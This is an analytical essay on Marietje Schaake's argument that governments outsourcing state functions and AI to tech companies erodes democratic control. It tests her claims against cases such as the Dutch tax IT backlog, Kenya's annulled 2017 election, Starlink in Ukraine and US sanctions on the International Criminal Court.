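# Marietje Schaake on governments outsourcing state functions and AI to tech companies

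## Why does Schaake say that outsourcing to tech companies weakens democracy?

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch politician and writer on technology policy. She argues that democratic governments have paid technology companies to do so much of the state's work that voters and parliaments are losing control of it. She sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, where she worked on trade, foreign affairs and technology. She then joined Stanford University as international policy director at the Cyber Policy Center and international policy fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), as the Cyber Policy Center announced. She is no longer the director, but she is a non-resident fellow at both institutions, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Marietje Schaake* and Stanford HAI's *Marietje Schaake*. Lawfare still called her the director in its notes to a May 2026 podcast, Klonick,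 Frazier and Schaake's *Scaling Laws* (2026). She also writes a column on technology and governance for the Financial Times.

Schaake made the case in her book *The Tech Coup* (2024), whose title is her name for the shift of power from democratic governments to tech companies. When Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting the Tech Coup*, asked her what the coup was, she called it "the power grab or the erosion of power" and described a whole ecosystem of companies that gain from it. That ecosystem includes small firms. In an interview with her own institute, Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), her examples included NSO Group, which makes the phone-hacking software Pegasus, and Clearview, which sells facial recognition. Breaking up the largest companies would therefore not resolve her complaint. She told Hendrix that antitrust and liability law address the question of power only indirectly.

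### What counts as outsourcing

A public body outsources a task when it pays a company to do it but remains responsible for it. Schaake cares most about state functions, which are tasks done under public authority, such as taxation, policing, defence and running elections. A tax office that pays a technology company to build and run its assessment software has outsourced part of a state function, but the office still has to answer for every wrong assessment.

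The phrase "tech coup" also covers decisions that no government delegated. In *Tech industry should not be deciding on political advertising*, Schaake (2019) objected to tech executives deciding which political advertisements and news sources are truthful. No ministry had hired Facebook to judge election advertising, so there was no contract to rewrite, and Schaake asked for legislation.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate concern from outsourcing itself. In *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, Schaake (2026) warned European leaders about American companies that market "sovereign" cloud and AI services. A Dutch ministry could address that concern by moving its systems from an American vendor to a Dutch one, but it would still be outsourcing just as much.

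### The argument in premises

Schaake's case against outsourcing is spread over interviews, columns and the book. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Governments have digitised mainly by buying from companies.
2. Each purchase drains expertise from the public body and leaves more information about the system in the vendor's hands.
3. A public body that has lost expertise finds the next contract harder to avoid.
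4. Companies work for profit and shareholders, while a government has to balance the interests of a whole population.
5. The legal duties of public bodies do not follow the work to the company.
6. In a democracy, whoever exercises public power should answer to the public for it.

Her conclusion is that outsourcing on the present scale takes public power out of democratic control.

"Digitization essentially meant privatization," Schaake told the podcast host Alix Dunn in *Is Digitisation Killing Democracy?* in 2025. Privatisation usually means transferring ownership or responsibility, but Schaake uses the word more loosely to mean that governments spent their money on companies' services when they could have hired technical staff and built up their own capability. A government that outsources a task stays responsible for it, but the knowledge needed to carry it out moves to the vendor. Governments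 accepted this, she said, because everyone told them that they had to digitise and that an administration without modern systems was stuck in the Middle Ages.

Schaake described a self-reinforcing cycle to Dunn. When a public body contracts out a system, its own staff stop learning how such systems work, and the vendor holds more and more of the data and technical knowledge as company property. When a new technology arrives or the system needs changing, nobody in-house knows how to do the work, so the body signs another contract and knows still less the next time. In a passage from her book quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup*, she calls the result "a hollowing out of governments' core capabilities". In *Book Review*, written for the Center for Digital Trust in Lausanne, Melanie Kolbe-Guyot reports Schaake's warning that departments could end up without the institutional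 memory to handle public health or national security by themselves.

This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint about lock-in, where a customer can no longer change vendors without great cost or disruption. An agency could switch freely among five competing vendors and still be unable to manage without a vendor. More competition would fix lock-in, but it would do little for an agency that can no longer tell a good bid from a bad one.

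Schaake argues that companies and governments have different incentives. A company has to make profits, please shareholders and outpace its competitors, whereas a government has to weigh different people and policy goals against each other within a limited budget. She told Dunn that she was not distinguishing between one company and another, so her point does not depend on any particular firm behaving badly. Good contracts can narrow the difference, since a vendor will deliver what it is paid to deliver, but somebody on the public side needs the expertise to know what to write into the contract.

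Schaake gave Stanford HAI three examples of how outsourcing can get around governments' legal duties. In many jurisdictions the police are not allowed to hack a suspect's device, so they hire a company to do it. American state and local governments are not allowed to discriminate between citizens on sensitive grounds, but they often use technology that does. Journalists can request government records under freedom of information law, but a company holding those records may keep them badly or refuse to release them on the grounds that they are proprietary. She proposes a "public accountability extension", which would make a company acting in a government's name as accountable as the government.

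The police example also adds a motive that the circle leaves out, which is avoiding legal limits. A force that hires hackers because the law forbids its own officers to hack is getting around a rule, whatever its technical skill. Schaake says that governments "hide behind companies" to avoid accountability. Hiring more engineers into the police would reduce their dependence on companies but would not address this evasion.

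In cybersecurity, it is hard to tell who is responsible. As Kolbe-Guyot summarises the book, companies think the state has the formal duty to protect national security, while government agencies rely on companies to build and secure the systems. A host of Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* applied the point to the Microsoft and CrowdStrike outage, which hit airlines and hospitals but seemed to be neither side's fault.

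Most of these premises are empirical. Staffing records, budgets and contract histories could show whether governments buy more than they build, whether contracts drain expertise, and whether agencies that lose expertise then buy more. Whether legal duties follow the work is a legal question, and the answer varies by country and contract. The premise about incentives combines a fact about companies with a judgement that this fact matters when the customer is a state. Only the premise that public power should answer to the public is purely normative. Schaake gives it considerable weight. In a line quoted in GCN Press' *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*, she writes that "the great outsourcing of government" is rewriting the social contract between the state and its citizens. Few of her critics would reject the principle. The dispute is over her factual claims, which she supports with a plausible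 mechanism and a set of cases, such as the Dutch tax authority's failed IT overhaul.

Schaake told Dunn that people do not really know how much money such contracts involve. Kolbe-Guyot lists a proposal from the book to develop measures of how far public institutions rely on commercial technology. Without such measures, it is hard to say how fast this reliance is growing, or whether it is growing in every department.

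### From trade secrets to lost skills

Schaake's argument has changed since she first made it. In her January 2020 Financial Times column, *Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny*, she wrote that technology companies "have governments over a barrel". Governments already relied on private systems to manage traffic, match pupils with schools and anticipate drought. The column was mainly about secrecy. She argued that openness is the default for a democratic government and secrecy the exception, while companies cite trade secrets to keep their algorithms closed. Some even used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to refuse data to researchers. She wanted regulators to stop companies from abusing trade secret protection.

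In September of that year, Schaake (2020) broadened her argument in *How democracies can claim back power in the digital world*. She argued that gaps in information, talent and compute (the processing power that large AI systems need) together produce a gap in power and accountability. Her example was a "smart city" company that adjusts traffic lights by monitoring cars. The public gets a road when a construction firm builds one, but the company that builds a traffic system may keep the insight and value that the system generates.

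The book added the hollowing out of government to her argument, and the loss of skill has become central in the 2025 interviews. In one of them, FARSIGHT's *The Tech Coup*, she said that the more central functions authorities hand to digital systems, the more they lose control, sovereignty and the competence to understand those systems. Disclosure solves the problem if it is only secrecy, but achieves much less on its own if the agency has also lost the people who could understand what the company discloses.

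### Why AI tightens the circle

In October 2024, the interviewer for Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…* asked Schaake why outsourcing, a long-standing practice, should be more worrying now. She answered that tech companies have amassed data, computing power, capital and talent on an unprecedented scale, and that their products, especially AI, are often opaque, highly personalised, "ever-changing, and unpredictable". A government agency can inspect a conventional program line by line if the contract allows it, but inspecting an AI model reveals far less, and the results of a test done before purchase may no longer hold after the vendor's next update.

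In a February 2024 Financial Times column, *AI is too important to be monopolised*, Schaake wrote that very few companies had the resources and talent to develop the most advanced AI. The US government had invested $3.3 billion in AI in 2022, while industry was investing tens of billions a year. The EU's AI Act would require companies to report matters such as energy use and data inputs, but it would respect trade secrecy, which left key details opaque. She warned of researchers' and smaller businesses' "fatal dependency" on Big Tech. Governments are in a somewhat different position, because few ministries want to train a frontier model. They want to use one and check what it does, which takes less money and a different kind of staff.

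Schaake has since told FARSIGHT that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that comparable performance was possible with fewer resources, which she saw as an opening for European entrepreneurs. If capable models become cheap to build, the shortage of computing power is a weaker reason to expect permanent dependence on a few firms. The shortage of skill remains, because agencies still need people who can choose, run and test the models.

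Fear of missing out speeds up this cycle. Schaake told Dunn that European leaders believe they "missed the boat" on companies like those in Silicon Valley and are determined not to miss it again with AI. They therefore embrace each new technology before asking how to govern it. An agency that signs a contract in a hurry has little time to work out which conditions to demand, and it has less expertise than it had for the previous contract.

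### Objections and replies

When FARSIGHT's interviewer suggested that companies are better than governments at building software, Schaake replied, "Definitely." She said private companies should develop the systems, but under rules, as they do with medicines and transport. She described herself as a liberal who believes in the private sector but thinks the market has overreached.

The comparison with medicines covers only part of her argument. Drug regulation works because the regulator employs scientists who can judge a company's evidence. Regulating government software would require similar experts in government, and outsourcing is supposed to have driven them out. Her position is consistent if companies build the software and the state keeps enough expertise to specify the work, check it and replace the vendor. The book proposes roughly this, with investment in in-house expertise and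 an expert service for government. It also fits what she told Dunn, that the idea that government cannot innovate is a framing that has served Silicon Valley well, and that governments should invest in capability where they lack it. Dunn brought up the US Digital Service, an in-house technology unit that Schaake discusses in the book, and said that the incoming American administration had destroyed it. The example suggests that governments can rebuild their expertise, but that a later government can undo the work.

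A harder version of the objection is that governments may outsource because they lacked skilled people to begin with. Schaake gave this some support when she told Hendrix that the EU's new AI Office faced a "rocky road" in finding staff with the right skills and paying them enough. Low public salaries would leave agencies short of engineers even if they had never signed a contract. This is consistent with the circle she describes, since weak agencies can turn to outsourcing and become weaker as a result. But if low pay is the main cause, cancelling contracts will not fix the shortage.

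The word "coup" suggests a seizure, but governments across the political spectrum signed these contracts willingly. Schaake largely concedes this. She told Dunn that her criticism of the leaders who let it happen is "at least as strong" as her criticism of the companies, and she told Project Syndicate that the extent of their abdication was "mind-boggling". She does not attribute it all to ignorance. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she argues that lawmakers go easy on the industry partly because they want to use its surveillance tools themselves and may want jobs in it later.

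Kolbe-Guyot at first thought the word "coup" was an overstatement and that tech leaders were strategically cosying up to the second Trump administration. She changed her mind in early 2025, when Elon Musk and other unelected business figures gained access to government systems and the power to end spending programmes. Those events support using the word for what happened in Washington that year, but they are little evidence that it fits three decades of ordinary contracts in The Hague or Berlin. Schaake similarly told Dunn that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was a very direct coup, while the one in her book is systemic. She also uses the word "abdication", which describes the systemic kind more accurately.

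One may ask why outsourcing is undemocratic if elected governments chose it and voters re-elected them. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer complains that Schaake does not blame the voters who keep electing these politicians, and that she offers little advice on how to build the political will for change. Her work does contain a partial answer to the first question, which is that citizens cannot judge contracts, costs and rules they never see. This is a fair argument against secret arrangements, but it is weaker where the contract was public and nobody minded.

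Kolbe-Guyot recommends the book warmly but argues that Schaake blurs technologies that are harmful in themselves with companies that behave badly, sometimes within a single chapter. One way to separate them is to ask whether the harm would disappear if civil servants ran the same system. Journalists would be able to get records that a vendor withholds, but a facial recognition system that misidentifies people would continue to do so. Schaake's comments on spyware mix the two criticisms. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she said that spyware violates privacy by default, which is an objection to the technology. Yet the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports her as contending that Pegasus would be a valuable weapon against terrorists if an accountable intelligence agency had developed it, which is an objection to private ownership and the only one of the two that concerns outsourcing.

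Kolbe-Guyot also thinks that Schaake blames democracy for something American capitalism caused. Schaake contrasts authoritarian states, which digitisation has strengthened, with democracies that trusted free markets to produce free societies. Kolbe-Guyot answers that the tech coup is in part a product of unfettered American market capitalism, a point Schaake touches on without developing. This argument is persuasive about where the companies came from and why they grew so large, but less persuasive about their customers, because European governments with quite different economic traditions also outsourced, and the cycle of lost expertise would be the same with a European vendor.

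Kolbe-Guyot's last complaint is that Schaake pays too little attention to how the US government itself uses tech companies for control at home and influence abroad. She finds it too simple to suggest, as the book seems to, that China directs its companies while American companies have captured their government. In 2025 Schaake still focused mainly on what the companies were doing, telling FARSIGHT that they were using state power to dismantle the state. If Kolbe-Guyot is right, some of the power that other governments hand to American vendors ends up with the US government, and a theory about companies escaping democratic control cannot fully describe that transfer.

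## Do the cases she cites bear her out?

Schaake cites a handful of cases to support her claim that governments lose control when they outsource. Two of them, the Dutch tax system and Kenya's 2017 election, are documented at length in official records, and in both a public body did most of the damage. Vendors' own decisions mattered more in her examples from war, policing and cybersecurity.

### The Dutch tax administration

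Schaake told Dunn that the Dutch tax authority had set aside six years to replace an outdated IT system, spent heavily on consultants to keep the old one running, and then missed its deadline. She said parliament could still adopt tax laws but should not expect the authority to implement them. She called this a literal example of IT problems blocking the democratic process.

Ministers have confirmed much of this. The junior finance minister, Marnix van Rij, wrote to parliament that the tax administration had already allocated all its IT capacity and in principle had no room for large policy changes during that cabinet's term (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023). He also told MPs that reform of the asset tax, which a court ruling had made necessary, would probably take until the end of 2026 (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office must prioritise sorting out its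 IT problems, says minister*, 2023). The governing parties had agreed to cut VAT on fruit and vegetables, but Computable reported that the old systems could not properly handle the change.

The VAT system dates from 1982, and officials can no longer change the tax rates in it, according to Nextens' account of findings by the Dutch Court of Audit. About €80 billion a year passes through it. Eelco Eerenberg, who later held Van Rij's post, wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 17 March that Parliament's wishes for VAT could barely be implemented, if at all. He added that a considerable number of employees worked full time retyping messages that the system had failed to process.

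Schaake's six years roughly match the official timetable. The VAT programme began in 2020, and in 2023 the Ministerie van Financiën planned to clear most of its overdue maintenance by 2026. It has told parliament that it now expects to replace the systems for payroll tax, income tax and VAT by 2028. However, her description of the effect on parliament is too sweeping. Parliament lost the ability to make large structural changes to some taxes, which is serious, but it could still make other changes. In 2022 the tax administration assessed more than 150 measures for feasibility and had implemented, or was going to implement, most of them. It also introduced new vehicle tax rules for electric cars on time in January 2025, after building a new system for that tax.

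The case is weaker as an example of outsourcing, because the state built most of the software itself. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 11 June, Eerenberg wrote that the tax administration levies and collects tax mainly with custom programs it developed. It runs them in its own data centres in Apeldoorn and employs the equivalent of about 3,600 full-time IT staff. He added that few comparable public bodies are in that position. Vendors still supply the layers underneath, including an IBM mainframe, and Van Rij mentioned technologies for which the administration hires many outside workers. This fits Schaake's remark about consultants, but it does not show that vendors caused the delay.

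The cause was neglect. Van Rij admitted that the state had invested too little in modernisation and that changing priorities had repeatedly delayed it. Reviewers had found that the administration had no multi-year plan for its IT work. With the asset tax, one delay led to another. When the Supreme Court ruled against the existing tax in 2021, the administration had to compensate taxpayers quickly, so it slowed its work on replacing software written in Cool:Gen, an old programming language that few people still know. But it could not introduce the new asset tax until it had replaced that software.

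The public body also lost expertise, even though it had kept its work in-house. Van Rij expected 900 IT employees to leave within five years, 650 of them through retirement, which meant replacing about 30 per cent of the IT directorate in a tight labour market. Schaake's cycle of lost expertise starts with a contract, but here the shortage of people who understood the systems arose without one.

Schaake has said something close to this herself. In Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*, she blamed the tax case on the government rather than on tech companies. She said it had trusted technology blindly, neglected its own talent and recognised the problem too late. That is fair, although "neglected" describes the shortage of particular skills better than it describes a department of 3,600 people. In her conversation with Dunn, however, she told the same story straight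 after claiming that digitisation meant privatisation, so a listener would naturally have taken it as an example.

The tax administration later turned to outsourcing to solve its VAT problems. In 2022, it decided to buy a ready-made package after an outside adviser said this would be faster and cheaper than building a system. A second adviser agreed that it would be faster. The contract went to an American company, Fast Enterprises, and became final in March 2025. Fast was to manage both the software and the servers in Apeldoorn, but a risk analysis in 2026 found that this left too much risk to the confidentiality of the data and the continuity of the service. The administration therefore decided to run the servers itself and deny Fast direct access to live tax data.

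That decision moved the first stage, VAT refunds for foreign businesses, from July 2026 to April 2027, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026). The nine-month delay matters, but a body without its own data centres and engineers would have found it much harder to make the change at all. This episode supports Schaake's advice to keep expertise in government better than the failed overhaul does.

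The backlog still limits what parliament can ask for. In September, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Eerenberg, 2026) reported that the date when there would be room for new projects had been pushed back again in five areas of the tax administration's work. Of the IT capacity the tax administration can allocate freely, about 55 per cent goes to modernisation, 40 per cent to legislation and other outside obligations, and 5 per cent to improvements.

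### Kenya's 2017 election

Futurepolis' interviewer told Schaake that voting technology from a French company, Safran, had failed in Kenya and that the election had to be annulled. He called it an example of a tech company becoming a single point of failure for democracy. Schaake agreed that the case had caused a lot of mistrust. She added that France and the EU promote free elections abroad but seemed unwilling to make sure that a French company acted in line with democracy.

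Kenya's electoral commission hired the vendor when it was called Safran Identity & Security, before a merger made it OT-Morpho, according to Biometric Update's *OT-Morpho denies claims Kenyan biometric voting system was hacked*. In Citizen Digital's *IEBC system wasn't hacked, French firm says*, the company said it supplied 45,000 tablets, which identified voters at 40,883 polling stations and sent the results as text and scanned images.

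On 1 September 2017, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election by four votes to two. In *Determination of Petition Without Reasons* (2017), the majority held that the electoral commission had "failed, neglected or refused" to run the election as the constitution and the law required. The majority found irregularities and illegalities, including in the transmission of results, and ordered a new election within 60 days.

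The detailed judgment centred on Form 34A, the paper form on which officials at each polling station recorded the local result. The law required the commission to send those results electronically to the constituency and national tallying centres, and to publish the forms online. Instead, the commission's chairman declared a winner based on constituency totals before he had all the polling station forms. The Supreme Court of Kenya noted that the commission later admitted it still had no authentic forms from 5,015 polling stations, which accounted for up to 3.5 million votes.

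The commission blamed the failure to transmit on missing 3G and 4G coverage at about 11,000 polling stations. The judges replied that a missing network "is not a failure of technology". They said the commission's IT staff must have known where coverage was poor, and that presiding officers could have travelled to a place with a signal within a few hours. The majority called the failure to transmit a clear violation of the law.

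What happened inside the computer system is less certain. The commission opposed the petitioners' request for access to its servers, saying it would endanger the data, and the court ordered read-only access. The commission then handed over logs on a hard disk and refused to disclose where they came from. In *Raila Amolo Odinga ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission ors*, the Supreme Court of Kenya drew an adverse inference, meaning that it held the missing evidence against the commission. It accepted that either someone had broken into the system and interfered with the data, officials had interfered with it themselves, or the commission would not admit that it had bungled.

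OT-Morpho denied any tampering and said it had given all the logs to the court's experts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OT-Morpho denies allegations of complicity in tampering with election results*. The court annulled the election for reasons other than defective tablets, but its inference about the servers did not clear the system either.

"Safran's technology failed and the election was annulled" is therefore a poor summary of the case. The better argument for Schaake's side is that Kenya's highest court could not find out what had happened inside a system that carried the country's election results. But a public commission kept the servers closed, and Kenyan law already required election technology to be verifiable, accountable and transparent. Extending public duties to the vendor would not have helped much while the commission ignored its own.

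Kenya also had a good reason to digitise. After violence over the disputed 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people, an official inquiry found that the manual system for tallying and announcing results was badly defective and recommended electronic transmission. Returning to manual tallying would have brought back the problem the technology was supposed to solve.

### Pegasus and police hacking

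NSO Group's Pegasus can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The company markets it as a tool against crime and terrorism, but governments have often used it against dissidents. Schaake makes this argument in the book, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Police can have reasons to buy hacking tools other than getting around a legal ban, the motive Schaake describes. Dutch police, for example, have been legally allowed to hack suspects' devices since 2019, with a judge's approval. A force with that authority may buy a tool because it cannot build one, which is much closer to the rest of her argument.

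Schaake told Futurepolis that spyware is an illegitimate product, but that it is worse when democratic states think they can use it for their own benefit and ignore the collateral damage. In the European Parliament, she worked on a law to curb the export of spyware to known human rights violators, but EU governments could still use it at home. The United States has restricted its own agencies' use of commercial spyware. She welcomed this but said it was an easy promise for a government that can develop good hacking tools itself.

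WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO is partial evidence against the claim that companies escape accountability. WhatsApp sued in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the foreign governments it worked for, but American courts rejected the argument, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California held the company liable. The governments that chose the targets would have been much harder to sue there, so in this case outsourcing gave WhatsApp a defendant it could sue. However, the case took five years, and the plaintiff was one of the largest technology companies in the world.

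### Private cybersecurity

Schaake writes that cybersecurity is "more of a business model than a policy model". She told Futurepolis that the companies that build and secure digital infrastructure now also carry out offensive operations "by way of defense". According to Kolbe-Guyot's summary of the book, these companies often know more about an attack than the authorities do, and are often first to name the attacker, because the systems are proprietary. Naming an attacker can start a diplomatic crisis, and companies have not signed the treaties that bind states.

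Financial pressures can conflict with security even in routine software upgrades. Schaake told Futurepolis that software companies keep moving customers to newer versions, and that a hospital that cannot afford the upgrade becomes very vulnerable to attack. This can happen even if the hospital chose its software sensibly.

Her claim that nobody knows who is responsible after a failure needs some qualification. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email accounts, which the company hosted, and that its security culture was inadequate. The board thus assigned responsibility clearly, but it could not fine Microsoft or order it to change anything. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Schaake, who told Futurepolis that Microsoft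 had had a great many security breaches, is more convincing when she complains about the lack of consequences.

### Starlink and the vendor's discretion

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, soon after Russia's 2022 invasion. According to Kolbe-Guyot's summary of the book, Schaake uses the case to warn that a single company could cripple a military operation by shutting off a service.

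Starlink coverage near Crimea was not on when Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet in September 2022, and Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable it. In the best-known version of the story, which appeared in Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Isaacson corrected this soon after publication. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine, including around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive later in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

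The correction matters for judging Musk's conduct but less for Schaake's argument, since refusing coverage also let a private citizen decide whether an attack could go ahead. Still, the case is an odd example of outsourcing. Donors and foreign governments supplied and paid for many of the terminals, and for the first year Ukraine had little contractual control over how SpaceX ran the service. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023. In most of Schaake's examples the trouble starts with a procurement contract, but here a proper one would have given governments more control.

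A dispute in early 2026, too late for her book to cover, tests her argument with a case in which a vendor used its discretion to restrain the state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Many people who would object to Musk's decision would welcome Anthropic's. But voters did not choose either company's leaders, and a different chief executive could have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

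Schaake's remarks on Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, suggest how she might treat both decisions alike. She told Dunn she would fully accept it as legitimate for the Trump administration to use its majorities to legislate, with the checks that involves, but not to ask companies to decide how to reform the government. By that standard, Congress should set the limits on military AI. Until it does, a vendor's refusal may be the only limit, and her argument gives no obvious reason to want it removed.

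### Palantir and the English health service

When Dunn mentioned the health service's contract with Palantir, an American data analytics company, Schaake replied that spending on such contracts would make you "fall off your chair". She said that voters notice what a government spends on itself, but that spending on outsourced tasks does not look like government spending. Dunn suspected that Palantir would renew its contract and charge large sums well into the future.

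The early history fits Dunn's suspicion. In March 2020, during the pandemic, Palantir began working for the English health service for £1. A two-year contract worth about £23 million followed that December. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to build a platform connecting data across hospitals, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. Even in a fair competition for the next contract, a vendor that already knows how a customer's data works has an advantage over its rivals.

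That is how lock-in usually begins, but rising prices do not prove it. The 2023 contract covered a much larger job, and other companies bid for it. To show lock-in, we would need to know how much it would cost hospitals to move their data and working routines to another system, and how long that would take. NHS England published the contract and its total value, but it blacked out large parts of the text, which made it difficult for outsiders to judge the terms.

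### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, a government came to depend on a system that it could not easily inspect, change or replace. Schaake is right that this can limit what elected representatives can do, and the Dutch VAT system is her clearest evidence. But the state built that system itself, so dependence on technology can weaken democratic control even when no vendor is involved. Her argument tends to treat dependence on technology and dependence on vendors as the same problem.

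The cases differ in who made the harmful decision. Dutch governments postponed maintenance and Kenyan officials disobeyed a court, so stricter rules for vendors would have changed little. Musk himself made the decision about Crimea, and a binding contract might have mattered a great deal. NSO and governments share responsibility for Pegasus, because NSO built the tool and governments picked the targets.

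None of the cases shows the whole cycle of contracts and lost expertise that Schaake describes. Palantir's growing contracts are consistent with it, but they don't show whether health service staff lost expertise. The Dutch tax administration lost scarce skills and then turned to a vendor, but it lost them mainly through retirement and years of postponed maintenance.

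## What changes when the cloud or AI supplier is foreign?

When the Dutch state hires an American company, the US government can give that company orders too. In 2025 and 2026, Schaake shifted her focus from the power tech companies themselves hold to how the US government can use those companies.

In her paper for a Dutch Senate hearing, *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, Schaake (2025) still called tech companies the new sovereigns, but she warned that Europe's almost total dependence on American technology could become a means of pressure, or even a weapon. At the hearing, transcribed in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025), she said the risk lay in the state forcing tech companies to serve its geopolitical aims, whatever their chief executives wanted.

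This partly answers Kolbe-Guyot's complaint that the book neglects how the US government uses tech companies. It also fits poorly with calling tech companies "sovereigns", since a company that has to obey a sanctions order is being used to exercise somebody else's power.

Schaake told the senators that it was hard to see how far the dependence went. She asked how much the Netherlands spends on cloud computing a year, or what contracts a university or a province has signed, and proposed a map of these dependencies. The Netherlands Court of Audit had made a start that January, when it found that ministries had skipped the required risk assessment for about two-thirds of their most important public cloud services, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied more than half of those services. Reijer Passchier, a legal scholar who spoke before Schaake, suggested switching Microsoft off for a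 day to see how much of the country's vital infrastructure still worked. He guessed that almost none would.

### How an American order reaches a European data centre

Suppose a Dutch ministry rents storage in Amsterdam from the subsidiary of an American cloud company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American investigator who wants the ministry's files can serve a warrant or subpoena on the American company without going through the Dutch authorities. The company must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. A warrant for the contents of messages requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime, and the company can challenge the order. EU privacy law restricts such transfers, so the company may have to break either American or EU law.

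The outcome depends on whether the American parent controls the data its subsidiary holds. It fairly clearly does if its engineers can log in and copy the files, but its control is easier to dispute if only European staff can do so.

Schaake also names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may matter more to a ministry because intelligence agencies often have a reason to read a foreign government's files and criminal investigators rarely do. Section 702 of the act allows intelligence agencies to require American service providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets.

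Encryption can block both kinds of order if only the customer holds the key. Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored data, but a company that also keeps the key can decrypt the data when ordered to. If the ministry keeps the key on its own equipment, the company can hand over only scrambled data. This works for storing files, but software that calculates a tax bill, or an AI model that summarises a case file, normally needs the readable text, which then sits in the memory of the company's machines. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory, but the ministry has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American as well.

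In her January 2026 column on sovereign cloud, Schaake accepted that some designs do isolate data, but said organisations typically use them only in highly sensitive contexts. She treated two different designs as one. A "zero trust" system checks every request for access, while an "air-gapped" system has no connection to outside networks. If a ministry runs an air-gapped system itself, the vendor has no connection through which to copy data, but the ministry still needs software updates and perhaps licence renewals.

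### When the service stops

Encryption does not help a customer whose account the vendor has closed. To prepare for that, a ministry needs a second copy of its data elsewhere and software that can run without the vendor.

Schaake's main example is Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025, barring American companies from giving him "financial, material, or technological" support under threat of fines and prison. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

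Who closed the account is in dispute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". That does not rule out Microsoft having closed Khan's own account. A spokesperson had already told the German news site heise online that the company was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's exclusion, according to the site's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 another Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

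Who closed the account hardly matters to Schaake's argument, because the sanctions led to its loss either way. But only one account was lost, and the court kept working. Passchier told the senators that Khan could no longer function, which goes further than the evidence. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer who studies the court's use of technology, told Justice Info that the sanctions had complicated its work without halting investigations. Microsoft also looked for a way to avoid a repeat. Its lawyers concluded that the company merely provided a platform and that customers should decide which of their employees could use it, heise online reported.

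That distinction between an official and an institution stopped protecting the court on 9 October 2026, when the United States imposed sanctions on the entire court. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that American companies have six months to end their business with it. The court had announced a year earlier that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. Its evidence systems will be harder to replace. The prosecutor's office built them with Microsoft and Accenture, and in 2022 the court signed a five-year contract with Relativity, a Chicago firm whose software its investigators use to review evidence. The EU could invoke its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but American companies would still be bound by American law.

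This is much stronger evidence for Schaake's argument than the email account was, although Washington openly wants to dismantle the court. Cutting off an allied government would be a much larger step, and American vendors would lose far more business.

Her second example is Ukraine, whose officials lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar in March 2025, while the Trump administration was pressing Kyiv to negotiate. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. Maxar said that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users of a government-run programme, and that Maxar's contracts with other customers were unaffected. Ukraine was therefore relying more on American aid than on a vendor. The episode is good evidence that Washington will use access to technology as leverage, but weaker evidence about what happens to a government that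 pays for its own service.

Schaake extended the warning to AI in a 2025 Financial Times column, *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'* (as carried on FT中文网, the newspaper's Chinese site). OpenAI was offering governments local data centres and AI services, which it described as "AI on democratic rails". Its first deal was with the United Arab Emirates, which the research group Freedom House rates "Not Free" (18 out of 100). Schaake asked how anyone could build democratic rails in a country hostile to free expression. She predicted that customers would lose expertise at home and become captive to the priorities of whoever was US president.

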